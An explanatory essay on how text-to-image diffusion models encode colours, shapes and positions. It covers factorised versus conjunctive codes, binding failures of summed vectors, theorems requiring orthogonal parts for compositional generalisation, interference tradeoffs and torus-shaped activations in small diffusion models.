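# How Generative Image Models Represent Discrete and Factorised Concepts in Continuous Latent Spaces

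## How image models turn words into pictures, and what a discrete or factorised code would be

A text-to-image model is a system of neural networks that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Given the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere", a good model draws exactly that, even if no training picture showed the two objects together. The model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers that can vary smoothly, but the prompt describes separate things, in this case two colours, two shapes and a pairing of each colour with one shape. A concept is a unit of meaning that an image can show, such as red or cube. A factor is a dimension along which images vary independently, such as colour or shape, and red and blue are values of the colour factor. A code is the pattern of numbers that represents a concept or a combination of concepts.

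How models build these codes matters because they can combine some concepts in new ways but not others. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) showed in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* that Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used open model, could draw lizards in novel colours but struggled with pandas, changing the background or the lighting instead of the animal. These results fit neither a model that stores colour as a part it can attach to any animal, which should have had no trouble with pandas, nor one that stores every coloured animal as an indivisible whole, which should have failed on the lizards too.

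### One prompt, step by step

Most current systems follow the latent diffusion design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Developers train such a system in two stages, as the essay *Generative modelling in latent space* explains. First they train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Then they freeze the autoencoder and train a generator to produce new grids. Working with grids makes the generator's task smaller, because most of the information in a photograph is detail that nobody notices, such as the exact position of each blade of grass, and the generator doesn't have to model it. In Stable Diffusion the grid has the shape 4×64×64, according to *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable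 Diffusion Models* (2025), so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432.

A pretrained language model, called the text encoder, processes the prompt. It splits "a red cube and a blue sphere" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs one vector for each. Together these vectors form the text embedding. Each vector depends on the token's context as well as the token itself, so the vector for "cube" can already contain some information about the "red" before it.

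Generation starts from a grid of the same shape as the compressed image, filled with random noise. The generator takes in this grid, a number for the current noise level, and the text embedding, which serves as the conditioning, the information that tells the model what to generate. During training, developers mix noise into compressed images and adjust the network until it predicts what they added. Recent models use a variant called flow matching, which Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) set out in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*. A clean compressed image x₀ and a sample of noise ε give the mixture

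x = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε,

where σ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to predict the velocity ε − x₀. To make a picture, the sampler starts at σ = 1 and moves the grid a little way against the predicted velocity, then queries the network again at the lower noise level, and so on down to σ = 0. In either variant the network's prediction amounts, after a rescaling, to an estimate of the score: the direction in which a noisy image should change to become more probable.

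The prompt influences each of these steps through cross-attention. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, every position in the grid supplies a query vector Q, and every token supplies a key K and a value V. The layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: it compares a position's query with the key of every token, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and hands the position the weighted average of the tokens' values. Where the cube is taking shape, high weights on "red" and "cube" would bring in the right information. Equal weights on "red" and "blue" would bring in a blend of the two, which is one simple way for a colour to end up on the wrong object. Newer models have changed the wiring. In Qwen-Image, which *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examines, text and image tokens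 keep separate parameters but share a single attention stream, so that information passes both ways.

When the noise has gone, the decoder converts the grid to pixels in a single pass.

### Three places where "red" could lie

A code for "red" could lie in the text embedding, in the compressed image, or in the generator's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes at every layer and every step. A finding about one of these places need not hold for the others, and a good deal of confusion comes from forgetting this. (Some recent models, the subject of *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), denoise pixels directly. They have no compressed image, which leaves two places.)

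Changing only the text embedding can improve how well images match their prompts. Abdulrahman and colleagues froze the generator of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and retrained only its text encoder on prompts that leave some content implicit, such as "a cherry tree in winter", which implies bare branches. Using an external language model to rewrite such prompts more explicitly had raised the share of requirements the images met from 37.7% to 50.8%. The retrained encoder recovered 41% of that gain without any rewriting, so some of the apparent failures of the generator came from the text embedding. Okawa and colleagues conditioned their own small models on explicit lists of factor values instead of sentences, so that a text encoder's failure to separate concepts would not be mistaken for a failure of the generator.

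The colour code in the compressed image is unusually easy to see. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 plain-coloured images with the autoencoder of FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs. After they averaged over positions, three directions accounted for all the variation. One direction tracked lightness. In the plane of the other two, hue formed a circle, and saturation was the distance from its centre. Plain swatches are weak evidence about photographs, so
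 it helps that Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, tested natural images on five autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. Adding a constant to one channel of the grid changed the decoded picture's colour but kept its content. Larger constants also began to disturb edges and textures, so these channels carry both colour and spatial detail.

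The grid also preserves layout. The cube's redness is stored where the cube is, so nothing else has to record which object is red. The text embedding has no such map, so the generator has to turn the word "red" beside "cube" into the colour red at the cube's position, and it does this in its activations.

### Two questions that are often run together

A code is discrete if it has a few distinct states, and continuous if every intermediate state is also in use. A code is factorised if it has a separate, reusable part for each factor. The opposite of a factorised code is a conjunctive code, which gives each combination of factors its own pattern and reuses no parts. Written language is both discrete and factorised, which may be why discussions of "symbolic" codes so often treat the two properties as one.

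A code can be discrete, factorised, both or neither. A shop that numbers its red cubes 4071 and its red spheres 2266 uses a discrete but conjunctive code, since nothing in the numbers marks that both products are red. The compressed image's colour code is continuous but factorised, since it separates lightness from hue. A caption reading "red cube" is both discrete and factorised.

A network that computes with continuous vectors can still have discrete codes, because it may use only a few well-separated regions of the space. In *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models to draw a blurred spot at given coordinates. Although the coordinates varied continuously, the models' activations encoded different values of the same coordinate in almost perpendicular directions, more like categories that overlap with their neighbours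 than like points on a line. Captions can also make a continuous quantity discrete before the generator receives it. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) notes that a caption turns many different areas into the one word "large". Some systems also restrict the compressed image itself to entries from a fixed codebook.

Whether a code is factorised matters more for learning than whether it is discrete. According to Liang and colleagues, if there are K factors with N values each, a model with a conjunctive code must learn roughly Nᴷ cases, one for each combination, while a model with a factorised code may need as few as K×N. For example, if the factors are colour, shape and horizontal position, with ten values each, the conjunctive model must learn about 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cases, while the factorised model may need only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Adding size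 as a fourth factor with ten values raises these numbers to 10,000 and 40.

The minimum is slightly lower, because one example shows a value of every factor at once. Okawa and colleagues used three factors with two values each, which gives eight combinations, and put the smallest adequate training set at four, consisting of one starting combination and three more that each change a single factor. For K factors with N values each, the general formula is 1 + K(N − 1), which gives 28 in the larger example. This count assumes that the model already treats the factors as independent, and whether training produces such a model is an empirical question. If it does, the model can generalise compositionally, meaning that it can correctly draw combinations absent from training by combining parts it had seen.

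### Adding vectors, and what a sum loses

The simplest factorised code is a sum. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call a set of vectors decomposable if the vector for every combination is the sum of one vector per factor value. The property also goes by the name of linear factorisation. With a shared average vector v₀ taken out, it reads

v(red cube) = v₀ + v(red) + v(cube).

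An equivalent condition is easier to check. The step from blue to red must be the same whatever the shape:

v(red cube) − v(blue cube) = v(red sphere) − v(blue sphere).

Real embeddings satisfy this only approximately. Averaging gives the nearest sum. In the simplest case, v(red) is the mean of the vectors for all red things minus the overall mean. Trager and colleagues call the resulting vectors "ideal words" because they don't match the embedding of any actual word. They tested ideal words with CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to place pictures and matching captions close together. On MIT-States, a collection of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object, replacing the 28,175 vectors for whole pairs with sums of 360 ideal words raised the share of correctly identified pairs from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a collection of shoe photographs, the share fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.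 Accuracy was low on both collections, but using sums reduced it little or not at all.

The same group then gave such sums to Stable Diffusion 2.1 as its text embedding. "A photo of a green house" is an awkward prompt because "house" changes the meaning of "green". Given v₀ + v(green) + v(house), where v(green) was averaged over several objects, the model drew houses that were green in colour. Replacing v(green) with other colour vectors also worked. The group showed sample pictures but gave no success rate. The pictures do show that a generator can use a code assembled from parts.

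All these prompts had one object. With two, addition runs into trouble:

v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(sphere) = v(blue) + v(cube) + v(red) + v(sphere).

The left side stands for the red cube and blue sphere and the right side for the blue cube and red sphere, but the two are equal because the order of terms doesn't change a sum. The sum loses binding, the record of which attribute or role belongs to which object. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves the general version for systems like CLIP that score a picture against a single caption vector. If that vector depends only on which words occur, the swapped captions get the same vector, and no image encoder can do better than chance at telling them apart.

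Plain sums of concept vectors describe trained encoders rather well. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that these sums explained up to 84% of the variance in CLIP's text embeddings of two-object scenes. But the small remainder held the binding, meaning the information about which concepts belong to the same object. When the researchers subtracted the concept vectors, a simple classifier could hardly recover the individual concepts (its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.06), yet it still identified the whole objects with an accuracy of 0.99. The share of variance explained is therefore not a measure of how much meaning the sum captures.

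A diffusion model can keep the pairing because its generator receives a vector for every token, not just one for the whole caption. A code can also use separate vectors for "first object red" and "second object red". The two sums then differ, but the model has to learn red twice. Tensor products can also keep the pairing, by multiplying the vectors for role and content instead of adding them.

Aliasing occurs when distinct concepts or combinations receive codes so similar that the model confuses them. In the example of the cube and the sphere, the codes are identical, but more often they are only close, and noise leads the model to mistake one for the other. The term comes from signal processing, and few writers on image models use it. Lo uses it more narrowly, for nested structures in which certain swaps leave the code unchanged. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language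 Models* (2026) instead describes "interference" between concept vectors and the resulting "illusory conjunctions", and treats both as a drawback of reusable codes. *Bound by semanticity* (2025) describes a "generalization-identification tradeoff", and other writers use the term entanglement.

Codes can also end up close together because the space has too few dimensions. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it has many more that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can assign concepts to those. Storing more concepts than the space has dimensions in this way is called superposition. Each concept slightly interferes with reading the others, but the method works as long as only a few concepts are active at a time.

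### What would count as evidence for a symbol-like code

Good pictures alone don't show that an image model has a discrete or factorised code. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) found that the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1 depended on how often the relations in a prompt had occurred in the training data, which should matter much less if the model applied a general rule. The paper argues that flexible recombination can therefore no longer be taken as a sign of abstract combinatorial structure inside a system, as it once was. The evidence has to come from the codes as well as the behaviour, and it has to meet four conditions.

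The parts must be reusable. The pattern for red should be the same, or nearly the same, in a red cube and a red sphere, and this should hold for combinations held out of training. The states must be distinct. If an experimenter gradually moves a code from "cube" to "sphere", the picture should stay a cube for a while and then change to a sphere, rather than pass through a series of rounded cubes. The code must also support binding, so that swapping the colours of two objects changes the pattern and produces the right picture. Finally, the code must have a causal effect on the image. A classifier can often extract a concept from activations that the network never uses for that concept, so the experimenter has to change the code, hold everything else fixed, and check that the picture changes as predicted.

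The colour code of the compressed image passes most of this test but fails the requirement for distinct states. The same shift recolours many different pictures, within limits, and position binds each colour to its object. The code also has a strong causal effect. Santamaria and colleagues raised FLUX's accuracy on a fine-grained set of named colours from 5.86% to 81.20% by steering the compressed image during generation. However, hue varies continuously around a circle, and the code has no boundary between the ranges we call "red" and "orange".

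## Mathematical limits on codes that share parts between concepts

A model that has learned red cubes, blue cubes and blue spheres may not be able to handle red spheres. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved that if a model trained in the standard way handles every combination after seeing only some, its code for each combination must be a sum of one part per factor (here, colour and shape), and the parts for different factors must be perpendicular. The theorem applies to embedding models such as CLIP, which turn an image into a vector. It doesn't cover generators, which work in the opposite direction.

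### Three conditions and the shape they force

The theorem assumes an encoder that turns each image into a vector, and a linear readout for each factor. The readout scores each possible value of the factor by taking a weighted sum of the vector's entries and adding a constant, then picks the value with the highest score. CLIP classifies images this way when the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a cat" serve as the weights.

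Uselis and colleagues place three conditions on such a system. Divisibility means that every combination has a region of the space where the readouts jointly predict it. Transferability means that readouts trained on any adequate training set classify all combinations correctly, including those they weren't trained on. Stability means that readouts trained on different adequate sets assign the same probabilities to every image. Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone sets a minimum size for the space.

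The proof covers factors with two values each. An adequate training set contains either just over half of all combinations, or one starting combination plus one variation for each factor. With two factors, both definitions mean any three of the four combinations.

Readouts usually learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. When a flat boundary can separate the classes, this procedure is known to converge on the boundary with the widest margin on both sides. In a training set of red cube, blue cube and blue sphere, the red cube is the only red example, so it lies on the edge of the margin. Each of the other three combinations is the only example of its colour in some other training set, and lies on the edge there. By stability, the boundary is the same for all these training sets, so all four combinations lie on the edges of one margin. Both red things then have one colour score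 and both blue things have the opposite score, which means that changing the shape does not affect the colour score.

The widest-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. By comparing pairs of training sets, Uselis and colleagues show that this line always joins a combination to its counterpart in the other colour, such as red cube to blue cube or red sphere to blue sphere. Both lines cross the same margin at right angles, so the step from blue to red is the same for cubes and spheres, which is the condition for linear factorisation. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so the step from cube to sphere must be parallel to the colour boundary and perpendicular to the colour step, which means the four codes form a rectangle.

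A slanted parallelogram shows why equal steps aren't enough. Suppose the blue cube is at (0, 0), the red cube at (1, 0), the blue sphere at (0.6, 1) and the red sphere at (1.6, 1). The step from blue to red is (1, 0) for both shapes, so the codes are exact sums. If the colour readout is trained on everything except the blue sphere, the closest red and blue examples are the two cubes, so the boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at x = 0.5. The blue sphere is at x = 0.6, so the readout misclassifies it as red. If the spheres were directly above the cubes, any three corners would be enough to classify the fourth. Uselis and colleagues prove the general converse for two-valued factors, that sums of perpendicular parts guarantee stable transfer.

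The slanted code still contains everything needed for recombination. Readouts built from estimates of its parts would correctly label the blue sphere as blue. The requirement that parts be perpendicular therefore comes from how gradient descent places boundaries, and it might not apply under a different learning rule. Stability is also a strong condition because it requires exact agreement at every point, and Uselis and colleagues themselves call it an idealisation. The theorem does not constrain a model that happens to generalise from its actual training set but would have failed with another.

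### How many dimensions the parts need

Each two-valued factor needs one boundary, so K factors need K boundaries that together cut the space into 2ᴷ regions, one for each combination of values. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three factors. By the same counting argument, K factors need at least K dimensions.

This minimum doesn't grow with the number of values, because a factor's values can lie in order along a single line. Colour, shape and horizontal position with ten values each would fit into three dimensions. But the ten colours would then crowd along one line, each close to its neighbours. Uselis and colleagues also consider a stricter code, in which the readout's score for a value has only two levels, one for a match and one for a mismatch, so all wrong values score equally. Such a code needs at least 1 + K(N − 1) dimensions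 for K factors with N values each, or 28 in this example. The same expression gave the size of the smallest adequate training set. The reasons are related, since the expression is the number of independent vectors needed to specify all the sums.

At the lower minimum of three dimensions, shape has to behave like a quantity, with "cube" somewhere between two other shapes, whereas at the higher minimum of 28, every value can be its own category. When Uselis and colleagues trained small models on synthetic data, those trained with the usual cross-entropy loss came closest to the lower minimum, while those trained with a version that scores each value separately needed about 2K dimensions.

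### How closely trained encoders fit

Existing encoders represent images partly as sums of a part for each concept. Uselis and colleagues tested CLIP, the similar model SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images without captions. They used image collections with known factors, such as dSprites, which shows simple shapes in different positions, sizes, orientations and colours. They estimated each part by averaging, as Trager and colleagues had done, and rescaled the space so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the result. The sums explained 0.4 to 0.6 of the variation, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

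The parts were also close to perpendicular. The average cosine similarity was 0.09 to 0.12 between directions belonging to different factors and 0.53 to 0.55 between directions within one factor, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. An untrained network showed a weaker version of this contrast, with 0.32 between factors, so training does not account for all of it.

The researchers also trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. Encoders whose codes were closer to sums did better on these unseen combinations. This is expected from the theorem, but it is a correlation across models, and a stronger encoder might do better on both measures for some other reason.

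In an earlier study, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), the same three researchers, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, trained image classifiers from scratch on two factors and chose which values appeared together. With three values per factor, each seen in two combinations, the classifiers were almost perfect on familiar combinations. On unseen pairings of digit and colour, their accuracy at recognising handwritten digits dropped by around 78%. Quadrupling the number of images of the same combinations hardly helped, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80% lower. Accuracy on unseen combinations did improve when the training data included more values and more combinations.

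The codes changed as the training data covered a larger share of the possible combinations. Below about 10%, even a readout trained afterwards on every combination couldn't recover the values reliably. In the middle range, the readout recovered them perfectly although the codes weren't yet sums of parts, so a readout can extract "red" from a network that has no reusable part for red. The classifiers' own accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80% in this range. Above 75%, sums of parts explained more than 0.8 of the variation in the codes, and accuracy on unseen combinations passed 90% on most of the collections.

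Uselis and colleagues also proved that if the codes are exact sums of their parts, a readout needs training on only two combinations per value. With ten colours and ten shapes, that would be 20 of the 100 combinations. But their networks developed this structure only after training on more than three quarters of the combinations, which left few to generalise to. The proof also assumes that the parts are independent enough to span 2N − 1 dimensions, 19 in this case, so it does not cover codes that place values along a line to use fewer dimensions.

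Pretrained encoders did better than the networks trained from scratch. When the researchers estimated the parts from two combinations per value, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor in every collection. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no encoder was accurate on everything.

All of this evidence is about recognition, where a linear readout only has to tell red from blue. A generator passes its conditioning through many nonlinear layers, which could in principle decode a representation that isn't a sum. The theorem also gives each image one colour and one shape, so it doesn't apply to scenes where two objects must each have their own colour. Liang and colleagues found nearly perpendicular position codes in small diffusion models, but these don't confirm the theorem, because the directions stood for values of the same factor and the theorem only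 constrains directions for different factors.

### What overlap within a factor costs

The theorem allows the representations of red and orange to be close together, which is useful because what a model learns about one colour then carries over to the other. In 2021 Frankland and colleagues argued that people and neural networks can handle only a few items at once because representing similar things similarly, which helps them generalise, also makes the items harder to tell apart. *Bound by semanticity* expresses this argument in formulas.

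A model holds two items in memory, such as two shades of colour, and has to match a target to one of them. In the generalisation test, the target is a new shade, and the right answer is the nearer item. In the identification test, the target is one of the two items. The model picks each item with a probability proportional to its similarity to the target. Similarity is 1 within a fixed radius and 0 beyond it, and b is the share of the space that lies inside the radius. As b grows, the codes go from sharp and separate to widely overlapping.

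In the generalisation test, exactly one of the items lies within the radius of the target with probability 2b(1 − b). That item must be the nearer one, so the model answers correctly. In all other cases both items have the same similarity to the target, and the choice is a coin toss. The probability of correct generalisation is therefore

p_S = 2b(1 − b) + ½[1 − 2b(1 − b)] = ½ + b − b².

In the identification test, the matching item always has similarity 1. The other item has it too with probability b, and then the choice is again a coin toss, so

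p_I = 1 − b/2.

These formulas assume a homogeneous space, meaning that the same share of the space lies within the radius of every point, as on a circle of evenly distributed hues. If some regions are more crowded than others, p_S is lower by the variance of b.

With n items, each of the other n − 1 has a chance b of interfering, and the model has to guess among all the items that look like a match. The probability of correct identification becomes

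p_I = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / (n·b).

*Bound by semanticity* gives a longer formula for generalisation with n items. The table shows the results for three values of b.

| b | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Generalisation, 10 items | Identification, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

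With two items, widening the radius from b = 0.1 to b = 0.5 raises generalisation from 0.59 to 0.75 and lowers identification from 0.95 to 0.75. Beyond 0.5, both get worse because the radius includes both items so often.

With ten items, identification accuracy at b = 0.5, the best setting for generalising with two items, falls from 0.75 to about 0.20, compared with 0.10 for blind guessing. For large n it is roughly 1/(bn), so doubling the number of items halves the accuracy. The narrow code with b = 0.1 does better than the b = 0.5 code on both tests, since with ten items there is a good chance that one of them is close to the target.

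The effect depends entirely on the limited radius. If similarity fell off exponentially with distance and the model could compare even the tiniest similarities exactly, a steeper fall would improve both scores. The limit is justified because real networks have noise and finite precision. Noise beyond the radius lowers the scores slightly. For two items at b = 0.5, both scores drop from 0.75 to about 0.70 if distant items keep a similarity of 0.1 instead of 0.

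### Tests in trained networks

The researchers first trained a tiny network to judge which of two points on a circle was nearer to a third. It had to encode 50 points in ten dimensions. Its identification and generalisation scores both rose until they reached the theoretical limit, after which identification kept improving while generalisation declined. A second network, trained only to reproduce its input, spread its codes as far apart as possible. It became good at identification but never improved at generalisation.

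In the network that judged distances, similarity declined gradually instead of dropping from 1 to 0, so the simple formulas matched it only roughly. For a linear decline on a circle with two items, the researchers derived

p_S ≈ ½ + b − 0.81b² and p_I ≈ 1 − 0.31b,

which fitted well. At b = 0.5 these give 0.80 and 0.85, where the simple formulas give 0.75 for both. So there is still a trade-off, but a milder one. Despite the word "universal" in the paper's title, the size of the cost depends on how similarity falls off with distance.

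Evidence from larger networks was mixed. The researchers fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs of 200 bird species, training it both to recognise the species and to judge which species are evolutionarily close. Giving more weight to the second task generally improved performance on it but worsened recognition. At one setting of the threshold that defined similarity, however, both scores improved. The theory allows for this if the network had not yet reached the limit, but in that case the experiment is not evidence that the limit was constraining its performance.

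The test closest to image generation used two vision-language models, Gemma and Qwen, which answer questions about pictures. Each model saw one picture with 4 to 12 coloured squares and another with a single target square, and had to name the matching square. Accuracy fell as the number of squares grew, and the n-item formula fitted the decline. However, the researchers chose b to fit the data, so the experiment tested only the shape of the curve. When language models had to say who in a list of up to 100 people was born in a given year, their accuracy fell only slowly as the list grew, which in the theory means that their codes for years had a small b.

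### How far the formulas carry over

"Generalisation" has a narrower meaning in these formulas than in the theorem about perpendicular parts. The quantity p_S measures how often a model correctly identifies which of several things is most similar to a new one, not whether it can draw a red sphere after seeing red cubes and blue spheres. The formulas also treat each item as a single point without parts, which *Bound by semanticity* names as a limitation.

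These formulas therefore don't apply to whole combinations in a factorised code. A red cube and a red sphere share their colour part, so their codes are similar overall. But if the parts are perpendicular, the readout for shape is unaffected by the shared part and separates the two as easily as if their colours differed. For single objects, sharing parts between combinations doesn't have the drawback that the formulas describe.

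The formulas are more plausible for neighbouring values of one factor, such as similar hues, positions or counts, and for several objects whose codes compete for the same readout. Cross-attention is the natural place to look for such competition in an image generator, because its weights behave much like the probabilities in the theory. However, attention can be very sharp, and tokens and objects each have their own vectors or positions, so ten objects in a picture don't necessarily count as ten competing items. None of the tests involved a generator. Swapped colours and wrong counts in generated images resemble the errors the formulas would predict, but they could have other causes.

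### Accidental overlap and overlap with a meaning

The reason two codes overlap matters as well as the degree. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. Incidental interference is a side effect of superposition. It occurs when unrelated concepts that rarely come up together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions to save space. Structural interference occurs when concepts overlap because they are related. For example, the days of the week may share a subspace because their order matters, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

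Their main example puts five concepts into three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along an axis perpendicular to that plane. Each hand sign overlaps with the other two, with a cosine of −½, but not with the coin. A standard measure of how much room a concept has is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the concept's direction and the sum runs over all concepts, including the concept itself. For rock this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds of a dimension, and for heads it is 1/(1 + 1), or half. The five shares add up to exactly three.

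Tools such as sparse autoencoders list the five directions separately, which leaves out this grouping. Ivanov and colleagues recover it from the matrix F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the concept directions. F doesn't depend on the order in which the concepts are listed. Its eigenspaces, the subspaces in which it scales every vector by the same factor, are the plane of the hand signs and the axis of the coin in this example. Concepts in different eigenspaces don't interfere with each other. The method can show that two concepts share a subspace, but whether they share it for a good reason depends on what the concepts mean.

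Overlap between related concepts can even improve a network's accuracy. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. In such a network the estimate for word i is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²·fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + cᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, cᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is the interference from other words. If the words are unrelated, the sum is noise, and the network needs the ReLU and a negative constant to suppress it. If they tend to occur together, the sum carries information. In the trained networks, "December" contributed to the estimate for "Christmas", and the months formed a circle.

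Networks used this overlap more when they had few dimensions or when the training method penalised large weights. The words formed clear clusters by meaning in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters faded with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added the penalty. In a simpler experiment with 12 concepts whose correlations formed a ring, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the concepts in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions put them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and a network with 12 gave each concept its own direction.

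This kind of overlap is less helpful for recombination. Prieto and colleagues note that it works less well on examples whose correlations differ from those in the training data, as they do in any new combination. If the code for "panda" already contributes to "black and white", ordinary pandas become easier to represent and blue ones harder. This is consistent with the trouble Stable Diffusion 2.1 had with pandas in novel colours, though there are other possible explanations. The perpendicular parts in the theorem lose the advantage on familiar combinations but treat familiar and unfamiliar ones equally.

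### Predicting failures from angles

Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that an ideal decoder can recover the active concepts exactly from overlapping codes if only a few are active and there is no noise. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Concept Search* that real networks are noisy, so errors should be most frequent where the concepts to be combined overlap most. If so, the angles between concept vectors should predict which combinations a model will get wrong. Adversarial Concept Search is their name for finding these combinations without running the model on them.

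Their measure, compositional interference, takes the directions that represent the concepts in a combination, averages each direction's absolute cosines with the others, and keeps the largest average. With two directions, it depends only on the angle between them. They first tested it on small transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions, trained on 4% to 80% of the possible commands in SCAN, an artificial language with commands such as "jump twice". Except in networks that got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, the commands with the highest interference were the ones the networks failed on most.

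The measure also worked on full-sized language models. One test used questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. Lu and colleagues kept only questions for which the model knew both facts separately, and took the concept vectors from questions about each fact alone. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. They calculated it over groups of questions with similar interference, which makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. But the measure also identified individual failures better than the model's overall failure rate would.

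Another test involved prompting the models for the same facts in different languages. Interference here was the overlap between a fact's vector, taken from an English prompt, and a set of directions typical of the other language. It predicted errors in every language for the Llama model, and the only exception among the other models was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Perhaps that model trained on so much Chinese text that it stores facts directly in Chinese and doesn't need to combine a fact with a language.

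These are the most direct results linking the geometry of codes to failed combinations, but they all concern language tasks. Recalling two facts in sequence is a different operation from drawing two attributes on one object. The results are also correlational. Lu and colleagues ruled out command length and word frequency as explanations in the SCAN experiments, but they didn't test whether moving two concept vectors apart in a trained model would remove the errors.

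## Reading the internal geometry of small diffusion models

The theorem about perpendicular parts does not establish how an image generator builds its codes. To find out, Liang and colleagues trained diffusion models on a task so simple that they could map the activations for every possible picture. The codes for the two factors were nearly perpendicular, as one might hope given the theorem.

### A spot on a canvas without edges

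Each 32-by-32-pixel training picture shows one blurred dark spot on a white background. The two factors are the spot's horizontal position x and its vertical position y. At the default spacing of a tenth of a pixel between positions, the training set contains 102,400 pictures. The model is a small U-Net, the type of convolutional network that Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses. It is conditioned on x and y, each converted into a separate vector. The model therefore receives the factors already separated, and the experiment tests whether it keeps them separate.

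A preliminary study by some of the same researchers had suggested that a diffusion model might not learn a spot's x and y positions separately. Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, tracked the activations through three phases of training. At first the activations had no visible structure, and the model drew no spot, several spots, or one in the wrong place. Then they formed a two-dimensional sheet on which the positions were jumbled, and the model mostly drew a single misplaced spot. Finally, the sheet became ordered and the spots appeared in the right places. The researchers also trained models on data with steps up to ten times finer in x than in y, expecting them to learn x faster. Instead, the two coordinates improved together, and y was generally more accurate. *Factorization and Compositional Generalization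 in Diffusion Models*, an MIT thesis on these experiments, likewise reports that denser data changes the overall speed of learning but not the relative speed of the two factors.

Learning speed is indirect evidence of whether a network codes x and y separately or jointly, since two separate codes may improve together because they depend on the same layers. The shape of the activations is more direct evidence, but a flat sheet is consistent with both. The activations form a plane if the network codes x along one line and y along another, and also if it stores each position as a point on a single map.

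For this reason Liang and colleagues joined the edges of the canvas, so that a spot leaving on the right comes back in on the left, and one leaving at the top comes back in at the bottom. Each coordinate now runs around a circle, and all pairs of values together form a torus. There are two standard ways to place a torus in space. With x and y written as angles, an ordinary torus, the surface of a doughnut, has three coordinates, for example

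((2 + cos y)·cos x, (2 + cos y)·sin x, sin y).

The flat or Clifford torus has four:

(cos x, sin x, cos y, sin y).

On the doughnut, the circle for x has radius 3 on the outer rim and radius 1 on the inner one, so the same change in x moves the activations three times as far at some values of y as at others. On the Clifford torus, that distance doesn't depend on y. Each point is the sum of a vector for x, (cos x, sin x, 0, 0), and a perpendicular vector for y, (0, 0, cos y, sin y), so x and y are linearly factorised.

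### Measuring the torus

Liang and colleagues first checked whether the activations formed a torus of some kind. They used persistent homology, which grows a ball around every data point and records which features last over a wide range of ball sizes. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity, and the model's activations had the same features. The method can't distinguish the two tori, because either can be deformed into the other without tearing.

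The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively use. It is

(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, the components being perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them. Four directions with equal variance give exactly 4, the value for a Clifford torus with equal circles. Four more directions with a quarter of that variance each would raise the ratio to 5.9. An ordinary torus can't exceed 3.

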